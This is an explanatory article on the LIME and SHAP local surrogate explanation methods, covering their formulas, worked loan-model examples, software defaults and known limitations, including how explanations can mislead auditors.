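# LIME and SHAP: local surrogate explanations of machine-learning models and how they can mislead

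## What is a local surrogate explanation, and what is it for?

A local surrogate explanation explains one prediction of a complex machine-learning model using a much simpler model that imitates the complex one near that prediction. Two methods dominate the field. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Both methods can use only the complex model's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model that turns inputs into numbers.

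### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. The bank's software used four entries on the application, called *features*: income, existing debt, years in the current job, and missed payments over the past two years. The software is a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "likely to repay" and "likely to default". Like most classifiers, it outputs a *predicted probability* as well as a label. This applicant's predicted probability of default is 0.62, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50.

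The reason would be easy to find in a *linear model*, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone who has the weights can work out how much the missed payments contributed to the total. Many lenders use models without such weights. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting combines many small decision trees into one prediction, and although a person can follow one tree, it is hardly possible to follow hundreds at once.

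Such a model is a *black box*, meaning that people can query it for outputs but either can't see its internal workings or don't use them in the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company owns it and keeps it secret. Both can be true of the same loan model. A third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey came from outside suppliers, so the firm making a decision may know little about the model it uses.

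LIME and SHAP require only the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. The method makes altered copies of the application, known as *perturbed inputs*. One copy might replace the missed payments with a more ordinary value, and another might replace both debt and income. The method sends each copy to the classifier, records the probability that comes back, and fits a simple model to the collected answers. That simple model is the *local surrogate*. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME, SHAP and several other methods all give it the same additive form:

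g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each of the M features has a z′, which is 1 when the feature keeps the applicant's own value and 0 when the method removes that value. In a text, removing a feature usually means deleting a word; in a photograph, it means greying out or blurring a patch of similar pixels. The term φ₀ is the surrogate's output when every z′ is 0. Each remaining φ is an *attribution*, the number that the explanation assigns to a feature as its contribution to this one prediction.

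For the refused applicant, φ₀ might be 0.30, with attributions of +0.25 for missed payments, +0.12 for debt, −0.05 for income and 0 for years in the job. Together with φ₀, these add up to 0.62, the model's output. SHAP's definition requires this exact match, whereas LIME's numbers only have to come close. The methods also weight the perturbed inputs differently. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, while SHAP derives its weights from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain among players.

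The +0.25 describes the classifier's behaviour, relative to whatever value the method put in place of the real one. It is not evidence that missed payments cause defaults. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, points out that attributions become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. The applicant also can't learn from the number what to change. That requires a *counterfactual explanation*, such as "with $5,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan", which a different family of methods produces.

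### Local or global, added afterwards or built in

The explanation above is *local* because it concerns one applicant. A *global* explanation describes the model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a feature that matters greatly across a data set may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. A credit model might depend mainly on income for most applicants, but on missed payments for the few who have several. A surrogate that fits one of those few would therefore poorly describe how the model treats most other applicants.

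People try to combine local explanations into a broader account of a model. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing the user a small, varied set of explained predictions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that planned to average attributions over everyone who received the same decision. But none of the study's interviewees reported using a global explanation method in a deployed product.

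LIME and SHAP are also *post hoc* methods, which means they are applied after training and don't change the original model. The alternative is to use a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a linear model with a few weights. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with readable models, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be that model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that readable models are often about as accurate on structured data with meaningful features, so the bank would lose little accuracy by using one.

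The main argument for post hoc methods is their flexibility. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted one tool that could compare any set of models, including types not yet invented, and Lundberg and Lee noted that complex models bring more benefit as data sets grow. Practice is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, and 18 reported using inherently interpretable models.

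### What people want the explanations for

The clearest early examples of using local surrogate explanations come from debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This pattern would not carry over to other text, but the accuracy score did not reveal it. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A list of attributions would quickly reveal that fault too.

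A second use is to justify a decision to the person it affects. Bhatt and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies they interviewed wanted to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions and to answer complaints. One firm that served lenders converted Shapley values into percentages, so a customer might learn that age, a characteristic that discrimination law often protects, accounted for 55% of the outcome.

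The use with the most at stake here is checking for discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes detecting discriminatory bias as one of the primary purposes of post hoc explanations. An auditor generates explanations for many individual decisions and looks for large attributions on features such as race or sex.

The evidence of actual use best fits the first of these purposes. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Attributions were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values the most common kind of attribution. The main audience was machine-learning engineers checking a model before release, and customers almost never saw the results. The firm with the percentages had not yet shown them to borrowers, and it had found that LIME in particular gave explanations that clashed with human intuition.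 Other organisations worried about slow computation, privacy, and explanations reflecting accidental correlations. Most of the organisations in the main set of interviews belonged to one industry partnership, so the study is better evidence of how firms used these tools than of how many did.

Later sources suggest that use has spread. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of firms already using AI applied some explainability method. The most common were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and Shapley additive explanations (64%). *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME output to show the features that matter most to their own stakeholders. This makes the output more useful to stakeholders, but it also means that someone has chosen which features they see.

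Explanation methods can be popular without satisfying their users. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on language software, and 73% expressed low satisfaction with their current explanation methods. The sample is small, a limitation noted in the paper. Interviewees said a main obstacle was the difficulty of judging whether an explanation is good.

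### Unequal outcomes and unfair reasons

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that cannot lawfully or fairly be the basis for a decision. Two different findings can suggest that a classifier treats groups defined by such an attribute unfairly.

*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. If a bank approves 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the demographic parity ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. The ratio is 1 when the rates are equal and 0 when one group is never approved. An auditor can calculate it from the decisions and the applicants' sex alone, without LIME or SHAP.

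The other concerns reasons, and attributions can provide evidence about them. A large attribution on sex suggests that the classifier uses sex. A small one is weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifier can instead use a *proxy*, such as years of unbroken employment, which may differ between men and women. If the application form omits sex, neither method can assign it an attribution, but the approval rates may still be 60 and 30.

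This distinction has practical consequences in US lending law. A revised version of Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the new rule asserts that the Act does not cover *disparate impact*, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the rule still forbids treating people differently because of a protected characteristic and intentionally using proxies, and that disparate-impact liability still exists more broadly. Under the Act, unequal approval rates therefore probably matter less than before, and evidence about what a model uses matters more.

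### Inputs that no applicant would submit

LIME and SHAP base their explanations on perturbed inputs, many of which are unrealistic. For example, changing an applicant's age to 19 but leaving 25 years in the current job describes someone who could not exist. An *off-distribution input* is one unlike those the model receives in real use. Sarpong and Commey give the simplest example, a data set in which two features always have equal values. Changing only one of them produces an input that could never occur in the data.

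Slack and colleagues examined this using records of 6,172 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. They perturbed the records as LIME does, then reduced the real and altered records to two dimensions and plotted them together. The altered records spread over a visibly different region from the real ones. Training does little to constrain a model's outputs for such inputs, so those outputs may have no bearing on its outputs for real people, but they still help determine the attributions.

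### Match, repeatability and arrangement

Whether an auditor should believe the +0.25 for missed payments depends on three things that can fail separately.

Local fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's near the input being explained. No additive formula will fit well where the model's output curves sharply. Even a surrogate that matches the outputs well can be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might produce those scores without using race, because race correlates with age and criminal history in such data.

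Stability is the extent to which an explanation stays the same across repeated runs or nearly identical inputs. LIME perturbs inputs at random, so a second run on the same application can give different attributions. A stable explanation can still fail to match the model, for example when a method fits the same straight line to the same curve every time.

The bank could have manipulated the explanation, since it supplies the model, may also supply the explanation, and has an interest in passing the audit. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race alone on real records, yet LIME and SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations of them. High fidelity and perfect repeatability would not rule out such manipulation if the auditor measured both on perturbed inputs, because such a classifier behaves well on those inputs.

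## How does LIME explain one prediction?

LIME computes its attributions by fitting a small regression to the perturbed inputs and the black box's outputs for them. Ribeiro and colleagues described a general method with replaceable parts and a specific version for text and images. The public LIME software also handles tables, such as loan applications, but it works rather differently on them.

### Two descriptions of the same input

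LIME keeps two descriptions of the input. The original description, x, is whatever the model takes in. For an image classifier, this is three colour values for every pixel, and for a text classifier, it may be a long list of numbers for each word. An explanation in those terms would be useless to a reader, so LIME also keeps an interpretable description, x′. This is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each part that a person can recognise, such as a word or a patch of an image.

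LIME makes a perturbed input by changing some of the ones in x′ to zeros, which gives the z′ of the additive formula. It then converts z′ back into an input the model can process, z, and records the model's output, f(z). In Ribeiro's 2016 blog post *LIME*, the sentence "I hate this movie" yields copies such as "I hate movie" and "I movie". The paper's version first picks at random how many parts to keep and then which ones, so lightly and heavily altered copies are both common.

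### Weighting the copies

The rule by which LIME gives closer copies more weight is called the *proximity kernel*:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original and the copy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line distance for images and, for text, cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. The *kernel width*, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. An unaltered copy has weight 1, and a copy at distance σ has weight 0.37.

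### The objective

LIME's explanation of x, written ξ(x), is the solution to this problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

"Argmin" means the choice of g that makes the total in brackets as small as possible. The other symbols are:

- f is the black box. For a classifier, f(x) is the predicted probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.
- G is a family of models simple enough to show to a user, such as linear models, short decision trees or lists of rules, and g is one member of it.
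- L is the local loss, which measures how badly g imitates f on the copies near x.
- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, for example the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear models for G and a weighted squared error for L:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss is the sum of the weighted squared errors over all the perturbed inputs. If the surrogate is wrong by 0.2 on a perturbed input with weight 1, the error adds 0.04 to the loss. The same error on one with weight 0.1 adds only 0.004, so errors far from the original input affect the fit less.

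The complexity penalty in this version is zero for up to K features and infinite for more, so it acts as a strict limit. Finding the best K features exactly is impractical, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 features from 100. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a shortcut based on *Lasso*, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. When the Lasso penalty is very high, all the weights are zero. As it falls, features enter the model, generally the more useful ones first. LIME keeps the first K features but replaces their Lasso weights, which the penalty has made too small, with new ones fitted by least squares.

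The software does this differently. By default, according to the LIME documentation, it adds features one at a time when K is 6 or less. For a larger K, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. It then fits the selected features by *ridge regression*, which penalizes the squares of the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found the results indistinguishable from those of least squares at default settings. The software also fits a constant term, φ₀, which the formula in the original paper omits.

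The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and how long the model takes to process each one. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

Anyone who can query the model can check LIME's weights. In the blog post, a classifier gave one newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME assigned weights of 0.14 and 0.12 to the words "Host" and "NNTP". Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and according to the post, it did.

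### A loan model with two features

With only two features, the whole calculation fits on a page. Suppose a loan model predicts the probability that an applicant will repay, using income (A) and savings (B). The applicant has both, and the model outputs 0.9. It outputs 0.4 with income alone, 0.3 with savings alone, and 0.2 with neither. In this example, the squared distance is the number of absent features, σ² is 1, and LIME uses each of the four combinations once.

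| Present | Model's output | Squared distance | Kernel weight | Surrogate's output | Surrogate's output with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.871 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.4 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.479 | 0.50 |
| Savings only | 0.3 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 2 | 0.135 | −0.014 | 0.10 |

No additive formula can match all four outputs. In the model, income adds 0.2 for someone without savings and 0.6 for someone with savings, but an additive surrogate must add the same amount for each. The surrogate's outputs for "both" and "neither" must therefore have the same sum as its outputs for the two single features. In the model, these sums are 1.1 and 0.7, so the surrogate's absolute errors must add up to at least 0.4.

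Weighted least squares divides this gap among the four rows in inverse proportion to their weights. The inverses are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 13.83. The error for the real applicant is therefore 0.4 × 1/13.83, or about 0.03. It is about 0.08 for each single feature and 0.21 for "neither". Subtracting one surrogate output from another gives the attributions:

- income: 0.871 − 0.379 = 0.49
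- savings: 0.871 − 0.479 = 0.39

The constant term is −0.01. It can be negative, unlike a probability, because a linear formula's outputs are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. The surrogate predicts 0.87 for the applicant, close to the model's 0.9.

With equal weights, the surrogate's error on each row is a quarter of the gap. The attributions become 0.40 for income and 0.30 for savings, and the surrogate predicts 0.80 for the applicant. Only the kernel has changed. The 0.40 is the unweighted average of income's two effects, 0.2 and 0.6. The kernel with σ² = 1 gives the larger effect 73% of the weight, because that effect applies to people who have savings, as this applicant does. An extremely narrow kernel would bring the attribution close to 0.60. None of these values is the true effect of income, because that effect depends on whether a person has savings.

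The limit K also affects the explanation. If K were 1, LIME would keep income at 0.49 and drop savings, even though removing this applicant's savings lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.4. The model may therefore still use a feature that a short LIME explanation leaves out.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports the same kind of result for a real language model, a neural network that rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together made the sentence positive. Someone reading the chart could easily conclude that the word "bad" by itself makes the network's rating more positive.

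### Switching off words and image patches

According to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the software makes each altered copy of a text by choosing a random number of distinct words and deleting every occurrence of each. Users can instead have it treat each occurrence separately and replace the chosen ones with a placeholder, but the documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order. A copy's weight depends only on the share of distinct words deleted. By the default formula, the weight is about 0.50 when half of them are deleted and about 0.02 when nine tenths are.

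Images need an extra step, because single pixels are too small to mean anything. The software first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called *superpixels*. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a picture cut into 72 patches. Each patch has a 50% chance of being off in each copy, so nearly all the copies lose between a third and two thirds of their patches. Copies missing only one or two patches, which would be the closest to the original, almost never occur.

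By default, the software fills a missing patch with that patch's average colour. An almost uniform patch, such as clear blue sky, looks much the same after the replacement, so the model's output barely changes and the attribution is near zero, even if the model relies on the sky. Garreau and Mardaoui derive this possibility from their formula for LIME's attributions. The user can choose a fixed colour such as black instead, but this may change the explanation.

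### Quartile bins for tables

LIME can't delete an income from a loan application the way it deletes a word from a sentence, so the software divides each numerical column into four *quartile bins*. Each bin holds a quarter of the people in a reference data set that the user supplies. If the boundaries for income are $28,000, $41,000 and $60,000, the interpretable feature for an applicant who earns $35,000 is "income between $28,000 and $41,000".

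Garreau and von Luxburg describe how the software makes each copy. For each numeric column, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability. It then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, using the mean and spread of the reference data in that bin. The feature is on if the new value falls in the applicant's bin, and off otherwise. For a categorical column, such as housing type, the software draws a category according to its frequency in the reference data, and the feature is on if the category matches the applicant's.

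"On" therefore means that a copy's value falls in the same bin as the applicant's, whereas for words and patches it means that the original stays in place. A copy with an income of $40,000 counts as having this applicant's income. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation depends only on which bins the input's values fall into. Two people who earn $29,000 and $40,000 and are otherwise alike will get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model approves one and refuses the other.

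The software also draws each column separately and ignores any correlation between them. This is one source of the unrealistic applicants described earlier.

The copies are not very local either. With four numerical columns, only one copy in 256 falls in the applicant's bin on every column, and with ten columns, about one in a million does. The kernel does little to correct this. According to the documentation, its default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The software weights each copy by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D² is the number of columns in a different bin and σ is the width. At the default width, a copy that differs in every column gets a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which proposes a more faithful variant of LIME, also concludes that the default width is too large to be truly local.

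Garreau and von Luxburg also derive the attributions for a very wide kernel. The attribution for income is then the model's average output for copies in the applicant's income bin minus its average output for copies in the other three bins, with all the other columns varying at random. If those averages were 0.30 and 0.22, the attribution would be +0.08. This number is a fairly general measure of how the model's output depends on income and provides little information about this applicant in particular.

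### The settings a user chooses

Five choices shape every LIME explanation. The table gives the software's defaults.

| Choice | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Quartile bin or category | Distinct word | Superpixel |
| Replacement when off | Value from another bin or category | Nothing (word deleted) | Patch's average colour |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25, with cosine distance multiplied by 100 | 0.25 |
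| Maximum number of features, K | 10 | 10 | 100,000 (in effect no limit) |
| Number of perturbed inputs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Kernel width is the hardest of these to justify. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Explaining the Explainer* that if the width is very large, the surrogate has to fit the model everywhere at once, which a linear formula can't do when the model is complicated. If the width is very small, only copies with every feature on keep any real weight, so the regression has nothing to compare them with and important features can vanish from the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose a value in between. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative attribution at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, on the scale where the default is 0.25.

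Using more perturbed inputs reduces random variation between runs but requires more queries to the model. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, that making an explanation more local can also make it slower to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues left the right number of samples and the best value of K to later theoretical work.

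Researchers don't always keep the defaults. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 perturbed inputs and a kernel width of 0.1. For a table with ten columns, the defaults are 5,000 and about 2.4. The two widths are not strictly comparable, because the study used a different software library and perturbed the values without the quartile bins, but its explanations could easily differ from those of the standard software for the same model. A study that says only that it used LIME has therefore not fully described its method. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that studies should report alongside their attributions, arguing that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

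### Limits that LIME's inventors acknowledged

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME can't work in some cases. Their first example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tint covers the whole picture, but LIME can only report which patches matter. Hiding one patch leaves the rest just as brown, and no list of patches can show that the colour was the reason. A better surrogate wouldn't help, because the problem is in representing the picture as patches.

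"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, suggests measuring the surrogate's fit on the perturbed inputs and showing the result to the user, in case the model curves too sharply for a linear surrogate. The software returns this fit as R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match. A low R² is a useful warning, but a high one can be too reassuring. The surrogate for the two-feature loan model has a weighted R² of 0.93, although its single figure for income, 0.49, represents two different effects, 0.2 and 0.6.

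Later in 2016, the same researchers raised a more basic difficulty in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which is that a linear explanation doesn't show how far from the original input it applies, or where within that region it is more or less accurate. A loan officer who has seen the 0.49 might use it for the next applicant, who has no savings and for whom income adds only 0.2.

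Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an alternative, the *anchor*, which is a rule that states the conditions under which it applies. For one model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, the anchor was that the model would almost always predict "no" for anyone without education beyond high school, whatever their other features. In simulated tests on income and hospital data, anchors predicted the model's output on new cases more accurately than linear explanations that covered the same share of cases. They noted that the models in these tests behaved simply over much of the data, which favours short rules.

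They also accepted that some decisions may require an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons, and that using a black box for those decisions may be unacceptable or even illegal.

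## How does SHAP explain one prediction, and what does a SHAP value mean?

SHAP uses the same additive formula as LIME, but replaces LIME's adjustable kernel with weights derived from Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a game's payoff among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Using these weights removes the arbitrary choice of kernel width, but the user still has to decide what the model's output should be when some features are absent.

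### An average over every order

A *coalition* is a set of features that SHAP treats as present while treating the rest as absent. The *value function*, v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in S are present. For the two-feature loan model, v is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.4 with income alone, 0.3 with savings alone and 0.9 with both.

Suppose the features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. The credit depends on the order:

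| Order | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Savings, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders, here 0.4 for income and 0.3 for savings. These values add up to 0.7, which is the model's output for the applicant (0.9) minus its output with neither feature (0.2). That 0.2 is φ₀ in the additive formula.

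For M features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that, when the features are put in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i joins S. With four features, the probability is 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1/12 for each of the three single features and each of the three pairs, and 1/4 for the coalition of all three other features. Feature i is therefore equally likely to join first, second, third or last.

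LIME with equal weights gave the same two attributions, but only SHAP's surrogate exactly matches the model for the applicant and for "neither". It outputs 0.6 instead of the model's 0.4 for income alone, and 0.5 instead of 0.3 for savings alone. These two errors of 0.2 add up to 0.4, still the minimum total, so SHAP has moved the error from the applicant and "neither" to the other two cases without reducing it.

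### Reading the average

Income's 0.4 is again an average of two effects, 0.2 and 0.6. Such an average can have the opposite sign from the effect the reader cares about. Lundberg and Lee give the example of a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with just a fever or just a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is +1. Yet without the fever, this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5.

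Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms, and their answers matched SHAP's much more closely than LIME's. This suggests that people find SHAP's division natural, but it doesn't show that the division helps them predict what the model will do.

A positive SHAP value doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's average output is 0, and someone with x = 1 gets 2, so the SHAP value is +2. But 2 is the model's maximum output, so raising x would lower that person's score.

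### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee argued for Shapley values on the basis of three properties that an additive explanation should have:

- *Local accuracy*: φ₀ and the attributions add up to the model's output for the explained input.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is already missing from the original input gets an attribution of zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition grows or stays the same, its attribution does not fall.

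Their theorem states that Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties, so LIME must violate local accuracy or consistency whenever its attributions differ from the Shapley values. In the loan example, LIME violated local accuracy because its surrogate gave 0.87 where the model gave 0.9.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, used a counterexample to show that the theorem is missing a requirement. Suppose an explanation always adds income before savings instead of averaging over orders. Income then gets 0.2 and savings gets 0.5. These attributions have all three properties, but they are not Shapley values. The missing requirement is *symmetry*, meaning that two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee believed that symmetry followed from the other properties. With symmetry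 added, the theorem follows from a 1985 result in game theory.

Even the repaired theorem doesn't guarantee that SHAP values are informative. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent inputs, each with an average of 0. If any input is missing, the model's average output is 0, so only adding the last feature changes it, and every feature gets an equal share of the credit. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. The equal split follows the formula correctly, but the reader can't tell from it which input to change.

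### Kernel SHAP

Computing Shapley values directly requires the model's output for every coalition of features. Four features form 16 coalitions, and 20 form more than a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

Lundberg and Lee found another route, which they named Kernel SHAP. They proved that LIME's weighted regression produces the Shapley values exactly if it has no complexity penalty, uses squared error, covers every coalition, and weights each coalition by this kernel:

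π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights for four features are:

| Features present | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite |
| 1 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | Infinite |

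The surrogate must match the model exactly wherever the weight is infinite. The software enforces this by setting φ₀ to the model's output with no features present and requiring the attributions to sum to the difference between the prediction and φ₀.

For the loan model, these two constraints set the constant to 0.2 and make the values for income and savings add up to 0.7. If the value for income is a, the value for savings is 0.7 − a. The surrogate's output is then 0.2 + a for income alone and 0.9 − a for savings alone, while the model's outputs are 0.4 and 0.3. The errors are a − 0.2 and 0.6 − a. Both coalitions have the same weight, so the regression minimizes the sum of the squared errors, which is smallest when a is 0.4. The value for savings is then 0.3.

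Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a copy that keeps one of the applicant's four values gets the same weight as a copy that keeps three. SHAP is local in that every coalition uses this applicant's own values, but it doesn't concentrate on applicants who closely resemble this one.

For models with many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, so the resulting SHAP values are estimates. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, it needed fewer model evaluations than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default number of evaluations is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. A model with 30 features has about a billion coalitions, and the default covers 2,108 of them. Each coalition requires a model output for every row of background data, so 100 rows would mean about 210,000 outputs for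 one explanation.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) offers a better way to choose the sample. Its method picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. The paper proves that the number of evaluations needed for a good approximation grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The gain over Kernel SHAP was largest when there were many features relative to the number of sampled coalitions.

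Since version 0.47, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library has kept only ten features by default. The attributions still add up to the right total, but in a model with 30 features, a zero may only mean that the feature was not among the ten selected. An auditor looking for a small but unlawful influence should check this setting first.

### Tree SHAP

SHAP values are much faster to calculate for models made of decision trees, such as gradient-boosted trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced Tree SHAP, which passes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all coalitions that reaches each leaf. The time required depends on the number of trees, the number of leaves in each and the square of their depth, instead of doubling with every added feature.

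Tree SHAP is exact because it accounts for every coalition instead of sampling some. But it is exact only for a particular value function, and the SHAP library offers two. It also needs access to the trees, so an auditor who can only query the model can't use it.

The units may differ too. For some common tree models, Tree SHAP by default explains the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an outcome happens to the probability that it doesn't. A 0.62 probability of default corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. Subtracting an attribution of +0.25 on this scale would lower the probability to 0.56, a drop of about 6 percentage points, not 25. The SHAP documentation warns that the total may therefore differ from the probability that the model reports.

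### What stands in for an absent feature

Most models can't process an application with blank entries, so SHAP fills them with values from *background data*, a set of reference examples such as past applicants. To find the output with only income present, Kernel SHAP gives every past applicant this applicant's income, keeps their other values, and averages the model's outputs. With no features present, the output is φ₀, the model's average output for the unchanged past applicants.

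This way of filling the blanks is the *marginal* value function:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_absent) ]

E means the average, x_S stands for this applicant's values for the present features, and X_absent stands for background values of the others. SHAP draws those values without regard to x_S. The *conditional* value function instead averages over people who share this applicant's present values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

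The marginal method can therefore create an impossible 19-year-old with 25 years in the current job. If age is the only feature present, the conditional method averages only over people aged 19, who have had their jobs for a few years at most. Many papers call the marginal method "interventional" and the conditional method "observational".

A SHAP value depends on the background data. Lundberg and Lee note that for a linear model with independent features, each feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose a model lowers the predicted probability of default by 0.01 for every extra $1,000 of income, and the applicant earns $35,000. If the background average is $45,000, the SHAP value for income is +0.10. If the average is $35,000, it is 0, although the model uses income in the same way. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the model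 ignores a feature, and whoever chooses the background data can influence the result.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this freedom when a refused applicant wants to know only about things that can change, such as education. They would compare the applicant with a single reference case, the *baseline*, that has the same age and other unchangeable characteristics, so that those characteristics get no credit.

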